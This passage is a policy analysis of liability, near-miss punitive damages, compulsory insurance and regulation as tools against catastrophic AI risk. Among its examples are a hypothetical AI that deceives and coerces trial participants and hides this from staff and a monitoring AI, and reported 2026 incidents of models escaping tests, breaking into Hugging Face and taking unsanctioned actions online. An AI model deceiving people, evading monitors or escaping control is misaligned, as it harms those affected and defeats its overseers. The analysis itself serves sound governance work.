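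Developers have since disagreed over a more direct limit on liability. In spring 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

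If OpenAI thought it could never be liable for a catastrophe, it would gain nothing from this protection, so its support suggests that it sees at least a small chance of liability. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can remove its liability for a catastrophe by spending $5 million on lobbying. The spending pays off if the company sees more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a judgment that would bankrupt it. If the lobbying has only a one in ten chance of succeeding, that threshold rises to 1 in 10,000. A company that lobbies for protection is therefore not completely indifferent to the risk, but it may still greatly underestimate it.

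A company that succeeds in limiting its liability lowers its counted share, m, instead of taking more care. OpenAI said it took its position in Illinois for a different reason, to avoid a confusing mixture of state rules. That concern may be real, but a uniform rule that held developers fully liable could also address it.

### Why a catastrophe would be different

The companies in these cases acted after people had died. Families found conversations saved on phones and computers, and similar complaints kept arriving. A developer that had been too optimistic about its safeguards could learn from each case and correct its mistake, but it may not have that chance after a catastrophe.

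It may also be much harder to work out what happened. Even in *Benavides*, Tesla said it could not find the crash data, and the plaintiffs needed an expert to recover it from the car. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that car crashes are visible and frequent, unlike many cyberattacks carried out with AI tools. If someone used a chatbot to help start a pandemic, investigators might not have the conversation or an obvious company to suspect.

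Most of the changes were also cheap. Parental controls and crisis messages cost OpenAI little compared with delaying a new model, and it withdrew GPT-4o once hardly anyone was using it. Character.AI gave up more when it banned open-ended chats for minors, but the company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. These cases are therefore weak evidence on whether liability would lead a developer to hold back its most valuable model for a year, which might be necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

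The damages in these cases would not have threatened a large developer's survival either. OpenAI could pay many awards the size of the one against Tesla, but not the damages from the largest catastrophes.

Some of the newer suits concern harms a little closer to the risks that worry researchers. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also complain of AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive people against their users' wishes. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, it could give developers a reason to be more careful before they release a model, when they can still make most of the decisions that affect the risk of a catastrophe.

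## Near-miss damages and compulsory insurance

Families have sued over chatbots for harm that the companies could afford to pay for. A catastrophe might leave nobody able to pay, so two proposals would charge developers for the risk beforehand. One would award very large damages after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The other would require developers to buy insurance before they release a dangerous model.

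### Charging for what could have happened

A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so Weil concludes in the magazine Noema that liability for the harm itself is a poor way to control the largest risks. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes to "pull forward" the liability instead. When a model causes harm that its developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

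Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The company was lucky in a way, because a system willing to deceive people might have waited for a chance to do far more harm.

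Suppose the court finds that using this system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is then $2 billion. Dividing that among the 100 plaintiffs gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Under ordinary strict liability, a developer worth $100 billion could lose only a tenth of the $1 trillion, so a 0.2% risk would cost it $200 million on average, and its counted share would be 0.1. If it expected to pay the $2 billion after a near miss, it would have a reason to take the whole risk into account. Near-miss damages therefore remove the reduction in the counted share that comes from inability to pay.

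Near-miss damages also help a little when a developer is overconfident. The court estimates the risk of catastrophe, so a developer that dismisses catastrophes but expects some small failures would still expect to pay large damages. A developer committed to its mission might care more about these damages than about bankruptcy after a disaster, because it would lose money it still needed for that mission.

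However, a developer that doesn't expect a near miss doesn't expect to pay damages for one. If its managers are sure that their safeguards would catch a deceptive system, an award of $20 million per plaintiff will influence them no more than one of $100,000. The damages multiplier discussed earlier fails with such managers for the same reason.

### If there is no warning

The $2 billion award gives the right incentive only if a near miss is certain. If the chance of one is one in ten, the developer expects to pay only $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The court would have to award ten times as much to make up the difference.

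| Chance of a near miss | Expected payment if the award is $2 billion | Award needed to charge for the full risk | Award per plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $4 billion | $40 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $20 million | $200 billion | $2 billion |

In the last row, the award would bankrupt the $100 billion developer, so the inability to pay returns.

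Weil's full formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, allows for this in principle. It sets the punitive damages for one plaintiff at

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

Here N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for, C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct, excluding those catastrophes. The last fraction, explained below, is 1 in this example. With a one in ten chance of a $10 million accident, C_T is $1 million, and each plaintiff gets $200 million, as in the table.

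However, Weil then suggests that courts could find C_T by measuring the harm the system actually did. That would be much easier, but it would bring each award back to $20 million, and the developer would pay for a tenth of the risk on average. Courts would have to choose between enormous awards and a weak incentive for developers to reduce the risk.

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his proposal would not work for catastrophes that are likely to come without warning. He sees no strong reason to think that such cases will be typical, and events in 2026 give his view some support. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes several. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Meta disclosed a similar escape in August.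 The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

These incidents show that models can fail in worrying ways without doing much damage, but the lack of damage is a problem for Weil's proposal because a court can award punitive damages only to someone with a claim for an actual loss. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety guardrails for the test, so in court it could argue that the escape was weak evidence of the risk from a released model.

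### If developers prevent only the small failures

A developer facing near-miss damages might work hard to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits while doing little to prevent large ones. In the drug trial, the developer could train the system not to deceive patients, who are likely to sue, without reducing the system's tendency to deceive the people meant to control it.

The last fraction in Weil's formula is meant to discourage this. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's type of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of that measure across all the injuries a company could afford to pay for. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophe risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophe risk by only 10%.

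Suppose the system is expected to do $10 million of harm by deceiving patients and another $10 million through billing errors, with values of 1 and 0.2 respectively. The formula allocates about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion to the patients and $330 million to the victims of billing errors. If the developer then prevents most of the billing errors, its expected punitive damages still total $2 billion, because the risk of catastrophe has not changed. The developer can reduce them only by making a catastrophe less likely.

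Weil acknowledges an exception. A developer that eliminated every injury it could afford to compensate would owe no punitive damages, even if the risk of catastrophe were as high as before. The formula also protects much less if courts calculate the award from the harm that actually happened. The award would then stay at $2 billion, and a developer that halved the chance of a near miss would halve its expected payment without making a catastrophe any less likely.

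Nobody yet knows how to measure E_P with any confidence. Measuring it requires estimating how much fixing one kind of misbehaviour would change the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil has asked AI safety researchers to develop methods for doing this.

### Estimating a catastrophe in court

To estimate N, Weil would have experts test the model for each path by which it could cause a catastrophe. They would estimate the chance that the model can follow that path and the chance that it would if it could. If these were 10% and 2%, the risk from that path would be 0.2%. The total across all paths would be a minimum, because the experts could not test paths they had not thought of.

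Small differences between the experts' estimates would greatly change the award. If the jury put the risk in the drug-trial example at 0.02%, the award would fall to $200 million, and at 2% it would rise to $20 billion. Weil's other example is a one in a million chance of human extinction. If a court valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, the developer would owe $80 billion for a risk that its managers might consider negligible.

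Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate like this, at least implicitly. A regulator has to make it before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how the system failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation because they think it avoids estimating the risk. But Weil's own rules limit the jury's advantage, because the formula uses the risk that a reasonable person in the developer's position would have estimated when the model was trained or released. Experts may use the accident to decide which paths to study, but not to raise their estimate of the risk. This is fair to developers, but it also lets a developer that underestimated the risk argue that its estimate was reasonable at the time.

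In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that developers could tell clearly from such awards what to fix. He expects courts' estimates to vary widely and to omit much of the available information. A developer might conclude that hiring good lawyers is a safer investment than improving its safeguards.

Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the company in Weil's example probably thought its system was safe. The $2 billion award is also 200 times the compensation, while the Supreme Court's usual limit is ten times. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to $100 million, or 5% of the expected harm from the catastrophe.

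Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that doing so would fit the purpose of punitive damages, which is to add deterrence when compensation deters too little. He would prefer legislation, because developers could then know the rule before the first case. Trout points out that the awards might still violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court derives its ceiling on awards from that right, so a legislature could not simply raise the ceiling.

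### Replacing the developer's estimate with an insurer's

Compulsory insurance does not depend on a near miss. Weil proposes an insurance requirement that would scale with a model's dangerous capabilities. To release a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or persuade investors to give it enough capital to cover the risk itself.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, sees compulsory insurance as a remedy for the winner's curse. An insurer is likely to be more cautious than the developer, because insurers charge extra when they are unsure of a risk. The premium is also a definite cost that the developer pays now, whereas damages are uncertain and may come years later. In theory, insurance can therefore correct two parts of the counted share, the developer's mistaken belief and the discount for delay.

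The result depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, but its developer thinks the chance is 0.1%. A precaution that costs $50 million a year would halve the risk. The table assumes that the developer or its insurer would pay the full damages, and that the insurer estimates the risk correctly and adds no profit margin.

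| Developer's situation | Yearly cost it expects without the precaution | Yearly saving it expects from the precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with accurate beliefs | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Uninsured and overconfident | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| Insured, with a premium that follows its risk | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Insured, with a premium based on its revenue | $200 million | $0 | No |

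In the third row, the developer takes the precaution even though it thinks the insurer is far too pessimistic. In the last row, it has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance (moral hazard), because the insurer will pay for the accident and the premium will stay the same. The premium can still prevent a release, since one that earns less than $200 million a year is no longer worthwhile.

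Trout relies partly on that second effect. He accepts that insurers may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one, but expects even a crude premium to discourage some releases. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that does not take certain precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use a second login step besides a password.

### Which insurer, and which risks?

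Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that sells insurance for AI systems and would probably gain from more demand for it. Two non-profit research groups, not AIUC, paid for his main study of the subject. He is also quite critical of the most obvious way to make insurance compulsory.

Trout thinks a law requiring many AI companies to insure against all kinds of harm, up to about $100 million, would do little good. Insurers would compete for customers, put little effort into estimating the risk and use later claims to work out what to charge. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers that cover only the company that owns them.

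Trout would instead cover only the few developers at the frontier and only specified catastrophes, with policies of at least $2 billion. The insurer would have to cover biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure, which insurers normally exclude. With that much at stake, it could not just wait for claims. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones.

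Trout would also ban captive insurers, whereas Weil would let a developer with enough capital insure itself. With its $131 billion in cash, Anthropic could probably meet a requirement of a few billion dollars without persuading any outside insurer that its models were safe. An overconfident developer would then keep using its own estimate of the risk, which the insurance was supposed to replace with an insurer's.

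Trout prefers mutuals, which are insurance companies owned by their customers. He reports that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making their customers safer involved mutuals. The members share the cost of each other's accidents, so they have a reason to check each other's work and pay for safety research. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, which would give it expertise that ordinary insurers lack.

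A mutual may fail to correct the developers' mistakes because the developers would own it. It could help if they make different mistakes, because the more cautious members would object to insuring the boldest one at the same price. But if they all underestimate the same danger, the mutual will probably underestimate it too. Trout would require a strong rating from an independent agency to guard against pressure to charge too little, but a rating agency may know even less about AI than the members do.

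Trout proposes that the government force insurers to create a joint pool if developers do not form a mutual. Insurers have told him that they would charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and that the market would probably fail above about $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. A large developer could easily afford that, so it might not delay a valuable model just to reduce the premium.

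An insurer's strongest power over such a developer would be to refuse to cover the model. But a government pool created to guarantee cover could hardly refuse every time it was worried, because the insurance requirement would then halt AI development, which Trout wants to avoid. The pool would have to rely mainly on the premiums it charged and the precautions it required.

Trout prefers strict liability, under which the insurer pays for an accident whether or not the company took enough care. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry might want to keep the accepted standard of care low, because a higher standard would make it easier for victims to win. This preference conflicts with the earlier finding that negligence works better for companies that underestimate a risk, but strict liability makes more sense if a competent insurer has replaced the company's estimate with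 a better one.

### How well insurers have monitored their customers

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, argue from history. They begin with Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance mutual, which encouraged people in Philadelphia to build in brick. They also say American car insurers, who set up a safety institute in 1959 and lobbied for airbags, contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile during the twentieth century. Insurers probably deserve some credit, but the institute did not exist for most of that century, and roads, seat belts and medical care also improved.

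Trout cites more direct evidence from a US study, which found that drivers became 30% safer when they let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, so the result may not apply to reckless ones. Insurers can also measure speeding and hard braking cheaply, but nobody has an equally good measure of how carefully a company tested an AI model.

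Pollution insurance has a mixed record. Trout cites two studies of small, frequent pollution in which insurance had little benefit or made companies less careful. For more serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, he concludes that insurance reduced harm. One of his sources, a 2011 study by Yin, Kunreuther and White, examined whether private insurance with risk-based premiums reduced leaks from underground fuel tanks. He doesn't expect a compensation fund to improve safety if it charges everyone the same rate, as the American oil spill fund does, which is financed mainly by a fixed tax per barrel.

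Fuel tanks suit insurance because insurers can compare thousands of similar tanks and see which ones leak. Their owners can also prevent most of the damage, which was the reason abandoned wells suited the Texas bond. A new AI model has no comparable track record, and an insurer would have only a handful of developers to compare.

Insurers have done much worse at monitoring executives. Trout cites a 2006 study by Baker and Griffith, which found that insurers covering directors and executives against lawsuits often did little to limit misconduct. That helps explain why Canadian companies with more of this insurance made worse takeovers. In another study, insurers that covered employers against discrimination claims mostly taught them how to avoid being sued, and put less effort into improving the workplace.

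Cyber insurance is perhaps the closest comparison with AI. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how insurers relied on long questionnaires that often missed important details, such as whether a company had set up its encryption properly. Insurers based most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. An insurer that wanted a more thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor.

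Insurers also had trouble learning from the attacks because companies rarely had to report them and criminals kept changing their methods. After a breach, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because a victim might use the record in court. This protected the insured company from liability but left the insurer knowing less about which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, especially because most insurers have few people who could assess a complex model.

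Trout looks at whether cyber insurers made money, and they did well. In 2017, the year of two very expensive attacks, they spent only about 32% of their premiums on claims. This is compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's account, since an insurer can charge enough in total without knowing which customers are careful. For deterrence, the failure Schwarcz and Wolff describe matters more. A developer whose insurer can't tell whether it is careful would be in the last row of the table above.

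Insurers can also overlook a type of disaster that has not happened yet. Trout reports that before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. The managers Kunreuther and Useem interviewed had similarly ignored improbable disasters until one struck. An insurer is therefore a useful check on a developer only if it takes seriously the catastrophe that the developer dismisses.

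### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Trout's main model is nuclear power. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required utilities to carry insurance, limited their liability and had the government back the insurers. The insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Its nuclear engineers inspect each plant, and the pool can add a surcharge to the plant's premium. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the government regulator's findings, which suggests that the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

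He also cites a 1981 analysis of the premiums, which implied that insurers expected serious reactor core damage about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor. A government-commissioned study in 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers reviewed the accident record and found that the insurers' estimate had been closer.

The analysis came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers may have raised their estimate because of the accident, so the analysis does not prove that they saw the danger first. Insurance had been compulsory for 22 years when the accident happened, but neither insurance nor government regulation prevented it.

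The strongest private monitoring came afterwards, when the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns among their operators. According to Trout, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to belong to the institute. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

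Few lawsuits could have done that before an accident. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from insurance, because the operators also feared the regulator and knew that another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry. AI developers have not yet had an accident that frightened them as much. The nuclear record is therefore stronger evidence that monitoring by insurers and competitors works after a disaster than that it can prevent the first one.

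Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI because it caps what a company can owe and leaves the public to bear the rest. He thinks the cap was more defensible for reactors, since engineers know how to make them safe and nobody yet knows how to do that for advanced AI. Trout replies in effect that a company can't pay more than it has, so a cap well above its wealth does little harm. He doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them scale back their activity. Scaling back may be the best result, though, when a developer is about to release a model that no known precaution would make safe.

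### The insurance market in 2026

Most ordinary business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover some of the harm it causes. But CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI from policies in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use their exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it.

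The insurers' caution is understandable, because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model and a single fault could harm all of them at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that this breaks one of the basic conditions for insurance, that customers' losses should be largely independent. Customers would not be willing to pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

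The same analysis finds little moral hazard among these businesses, because they do not control the model. For the same reason, insuring them does little to make the developer more careful. Their insurers may also recover little from the developer. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard contract caps the company's liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. This reduces the developer's liability to the businesses that use the model most, although the contract does not bind third parties whom the model injures.

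Frontier developers can buy little insurance. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers. Some new companies specialise in AI insurance, but they sell small policies, mostly to businesses that build or use AI products. One of them, AIUC, requires its customers to pass an audit and repeats the tests every quarter. This is closer to what the theory requires than the questionnaires cyber insurers use.

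Trout puts the largest individual policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, in the low billions of dollars, so a company would have to hold several to reach the commercial limit of about $20 billion. The table compares these amounts with a $20 billion accident and a $1 trillion catastrophe.

| Source of cover | Amount | Share of a $20 billion accident | Share of a $1 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
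| Largest policy from Armilla, a specialist AI insurer | $25 million | 0.13% | 0.0025% |
| Largest policy from AIUC | $50 million | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 | $300 million | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Trout's proposed minimum | $2 billion | 10% | 0.2% |
| Approximate limit of commercial insurance | $20 billion | 100% | 2% |

Even an insurer that estimated the risk perfectly would charge only for the part of the loss it covered. With $20 billion of cover, halving a 1% annual risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe would reduce the fair premium by $100 million a year, although it would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion a year. The insurer might still insist on precautions that made a catastrophe less likely, but only as far as they protected its own $20 billion.

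Some people expect the shortage to be temporary. According to CSIS, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that AI would be easier to insure than many people feared. Insurers have already paid some claims involving AI under ordinary policies, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS is more pessimistic and notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. CSIS's sponsor, Fathom, promotes independent verification of AI systems, one of the remedies CSIS recommends.

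### Losses too large for private insurers

Governments have usually stepped in when insurers would not cover a catastrophe, as they did for nuclear accidents and terrorism. CSIS describes a plan for AI from a July 2026 report by AIUC, several large insurance firms, and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation. Private insurance would pay first, up to about $500 million, and an industry-financed fund would add tens of billions. CSIS would have the government pay only for losses above that.

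If five developers shared a $20 billion fund equally, each would lose $4 billion when any one of them caused a catastrophe. This might influence an overconfident developer more than its own liability does, because it may be sure its own models are safe but think its rivals are careless. It would then have a reason to demand inspections of everyone. But if the companies paid only after an accident, as nuclear operators do for their shared layer of cover, a developer that also thought all its rivals were safe would not expect to pay.

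Government insurance can also fail to make anyone more careful. Trout points out that the fees for government cover of nuclear plants depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so making a plant of a given size safer did not lower its fee.

Trout would instead charge AI developers a fee for each large training run, based on how likely a disaster seemed. The government would survey independent experts and the developers themselves using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that also asks people to predict others' answers and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. To remove the temptation to cheat, the government could calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's own answer.

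The fee could cover even extinction, because the government would collect the money before any disaster and spend some of it on safety research. A developer would have to pay the fee even if it underestimated the risk. Trout admits that the survey method needs more testing. The method can only make experts report their beliefs honestly, so the fee would still be too low if most of them underestimated the danger. Trout compares the fee to a tax. No victim would have to sue, and no court would have to find anyone at fault.

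## Rules set in advance compared with liability

A fee or an insurance premium makes a developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong, but the developer still decides how careful to be. A rule set in advance takes away part of that decision. It might require a particular test, give inspectors access to the company, or forbid a release until an official approves it.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether it could escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thinks society has broadly chosen well, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

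### Five tests for frontier AI

Shavell's first test favours liability. Developers know far more about their own models than any official does, and Ramakrishnan points out that many of the best independent evaluators used to work for those developers. A regulator that cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer ones and too lax for the rest. This problem is smaller for frontier AI, because there are few developers and a regulator could examine each one separately.

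The next two tests, a developer's ability to pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit, favour rules over liability for the largest catastrophes. No developer could pay for such a catastrophe in full, and the victims might be unable to trace it to a model.

Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts examine a company's conduct only after someone has been hurt. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) adds that courts should therefore look at each case in more detail than a regulator would. This cost advantage is small because there are so few developers. Placing 20 full-time evaluators at each of six developers, at $500,000 per evaluator, would cost $60 million a year. That would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident by 0.3 percentage points.

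This report adds a fifth test, whether the company believes in the risk. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) covers a version of it. In the paper's numerical example, risk falls exponentially with care, as in the earlier calculations. Each company knows how much harm its accident would do, between $10,000 and $100,000. The regulator knows how common each level of harm is, but not which companies would cause it. The best rule, used alone, requires about $86 of care.

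| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best required care if liability also applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Rule | $86 |

In the first two rows, the regulator can relax its rule because liability leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the rule requires. In the last row, liability is too weak to influence any company, so it adds nothing to the rule.

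Shavell then supposes that companies may misjudge part of the harm. They assume this part adds $10,000 to every accident, while the regulator knows the true figure. For companies like those in the first row, the best rule still requires $70 of care if the companies are right. It requires $81 if the true figure is $20,000, and no rule is needed if the true figure is zero. The more companies underestimate the harm, the stricter the rule should be.

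The companies Shavell describes lack information that the regulator has. An overconfident developer may have seen the same test results as the regulator and concluded that the risk was lower, so giving it more information might not help. A rule could still make it take the precaution.

### Fines and the power to stop a launch

A rule has to be enforced against companies that think it pointless. Suppose the law requires the $150 million of care from the earlier example, and the company is also strictly liable for any accident. A company with a counted share of 0.1 would rather spend $35 million. Breaking the rule saves it $115 million on care and adds only about $45 million to the liability it counts, for a gain of about $70 million. A company that sees no risk gains the full $150 million.

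| Counted share (m) | Gain from ignoring the rule, before any fine |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $10 million |
| 0.1 | $70 million |
| 0.05 | $102 million |
| 0 | $150 million |

An expected fine above $150 million would make every company in the table comply, whatever it believed about accidents. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine itself would have to exceed $300 million. A $1 million fine, even if certain, would change the behaviour only of companies that already counted more than about 81% of the harm.

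The rule works only if the company expects a large enough fine for breaking it. In Thornton and colleagues' survey, most of the managers who guessed the size of a fine guessed too low by a factor of ten. A company that made the same mistake here would comply only if the true expected fine were above $1.5 billion. But this mistake is easier to correct than a mistake about catastrophes, because a regulator can announce its fines and send inspectors every month.

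If officials can block a launch, they don't need to set the fine correctly. A developer that sees no danger in its model still has to satisfy the officials before selling it. This matters most for a committed developer, which might value a release at more than any ordinary fine. In the earlier example, a developer worth $500 billion that saw a 10% chance of catastrophe had an expected loss from liability of at most $50 billion. If officials had a 90% chance of catching an illegal release and would close the company for it, the expected loss would be $450 billion. That figure depends on the chance of getting caught, which the developer has less reason to dismiss than the chance of catastrophe.

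Committed developers may try to evade rules too, as OceanGate did. An AI developer could move to another country, or use a powerful model inside the company without releasing it. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the OpenAI models that escaped during a test in July 2026.

### What workplace inspections achieve

The best evidence that inspections prevent harm comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Random selection avoids a problem in earlier research, which is that inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident,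 and injuries tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection.

Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries, and their injury costs fell by 26%. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They used workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep better accident records, which can make it look as if accidents have increased. A regulator that required AI developers to report incidents would have the same difficulty judging whether its rules worked.

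The inspections did no detectable damage to the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment and payroll did not fall measurably either. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall of as much as 8%.

Levine calculates that an inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. These firms already had to pay for workers' compensation, yet they had not taken some worthwhile precautions. They may have underestimated the danger or not known what to fix. Liability was also a weak incentive for many of them, because they averaged only 34 employees and their premiums would not have depended much on their own accidents.

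Later research on federal inspections supports the result. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme that also chose some workplaces at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

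OSHA gave priority for inspection to workplaces whose injury rate was above a cutoff. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it. An inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work or on restricted duties by about 20%. The effect was less clear for all injuries combined and outside manufacturing, and a similar analysis by other researchers, using a single year of data, found no significant effect.

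Li and Singleton think most earlier studies found little or no effect, but Levine thinks most recent studies broadly agree with his. The two randomised studies deserve more weight than either tally of studies, because their results are least likely to mix the effect of an inspection with the effect of whatever prompted it.

Publicizing the results of inspections can also influence companies that were not inspected. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious violations. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Employers seemed to worry about how their own workers would react. AI developers compete hard for researchers, so a public finding that one of them had broken a safety rule might have a similar effect.

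All of this research concerns frequent injuries with familiar causes, where an inspector knows what to check, such as whether a saw has a guard. An inspector at an AI company would often have to judge whether a test nobody had used before was good enough, and the inspection studies cannot show how well that would work.

### When liability discourages developers from looking

A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to look for dangers, because plaintiffs could use its records against it. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main reasons that liability alone is not enough to govern frontier AI.

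Suppose a flaw in a model will do $1 billion of harm on average. If the developer never looks for it, the victims have little evidence and a 20% chance of winning, so the developer expects to pay $200 million. If the developer tests the model, finds the flaw and halves the harm, its test records raise the victims' chance of winning to 60%. It then expects to pay $300 million, although testing has prevented $500 million of harm. If it could fix the flaw completely, it would expect to pay nothing, so the disincentive to test is strongest for dangers that a developer can find but can't yet eliminate.

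Other industries have the same incentive, but regulators require many of them to test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks the lack of such requirements is especially dangerous for AI because society depends on developers to discover risks that are not yet well understood, such as a model evading human control. Independent evaluators can only partly make up for this because they need the developers' permission to examine the models.

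In 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested that strict liability might help, because plaintiffs would no longer have to prove carelessness. In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan doubts this. He argues that a record of known dangers would still expose the developer to punitive damages, and that evidence that the model caused the harm would become more valuable to plaintiffs because they would have to prove little else. A strictly liable developer might even publish a model's weights to make attacks harder to trace, whereas under negligence it would risk a jury finding the publication careless.

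Testing can also help a developer in court. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI cited its "thorough" safety testing as evidence of reasonable care. Lawsuits also uncover existing records, as they did at DuPont. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and a court can now examine that claim. Both OpenAI and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped from tests, so fear of lawsuits has not kept developers silent about everything. The argument is convincing about the direction of the incentive, but nobody has measured its strength at AI companies.

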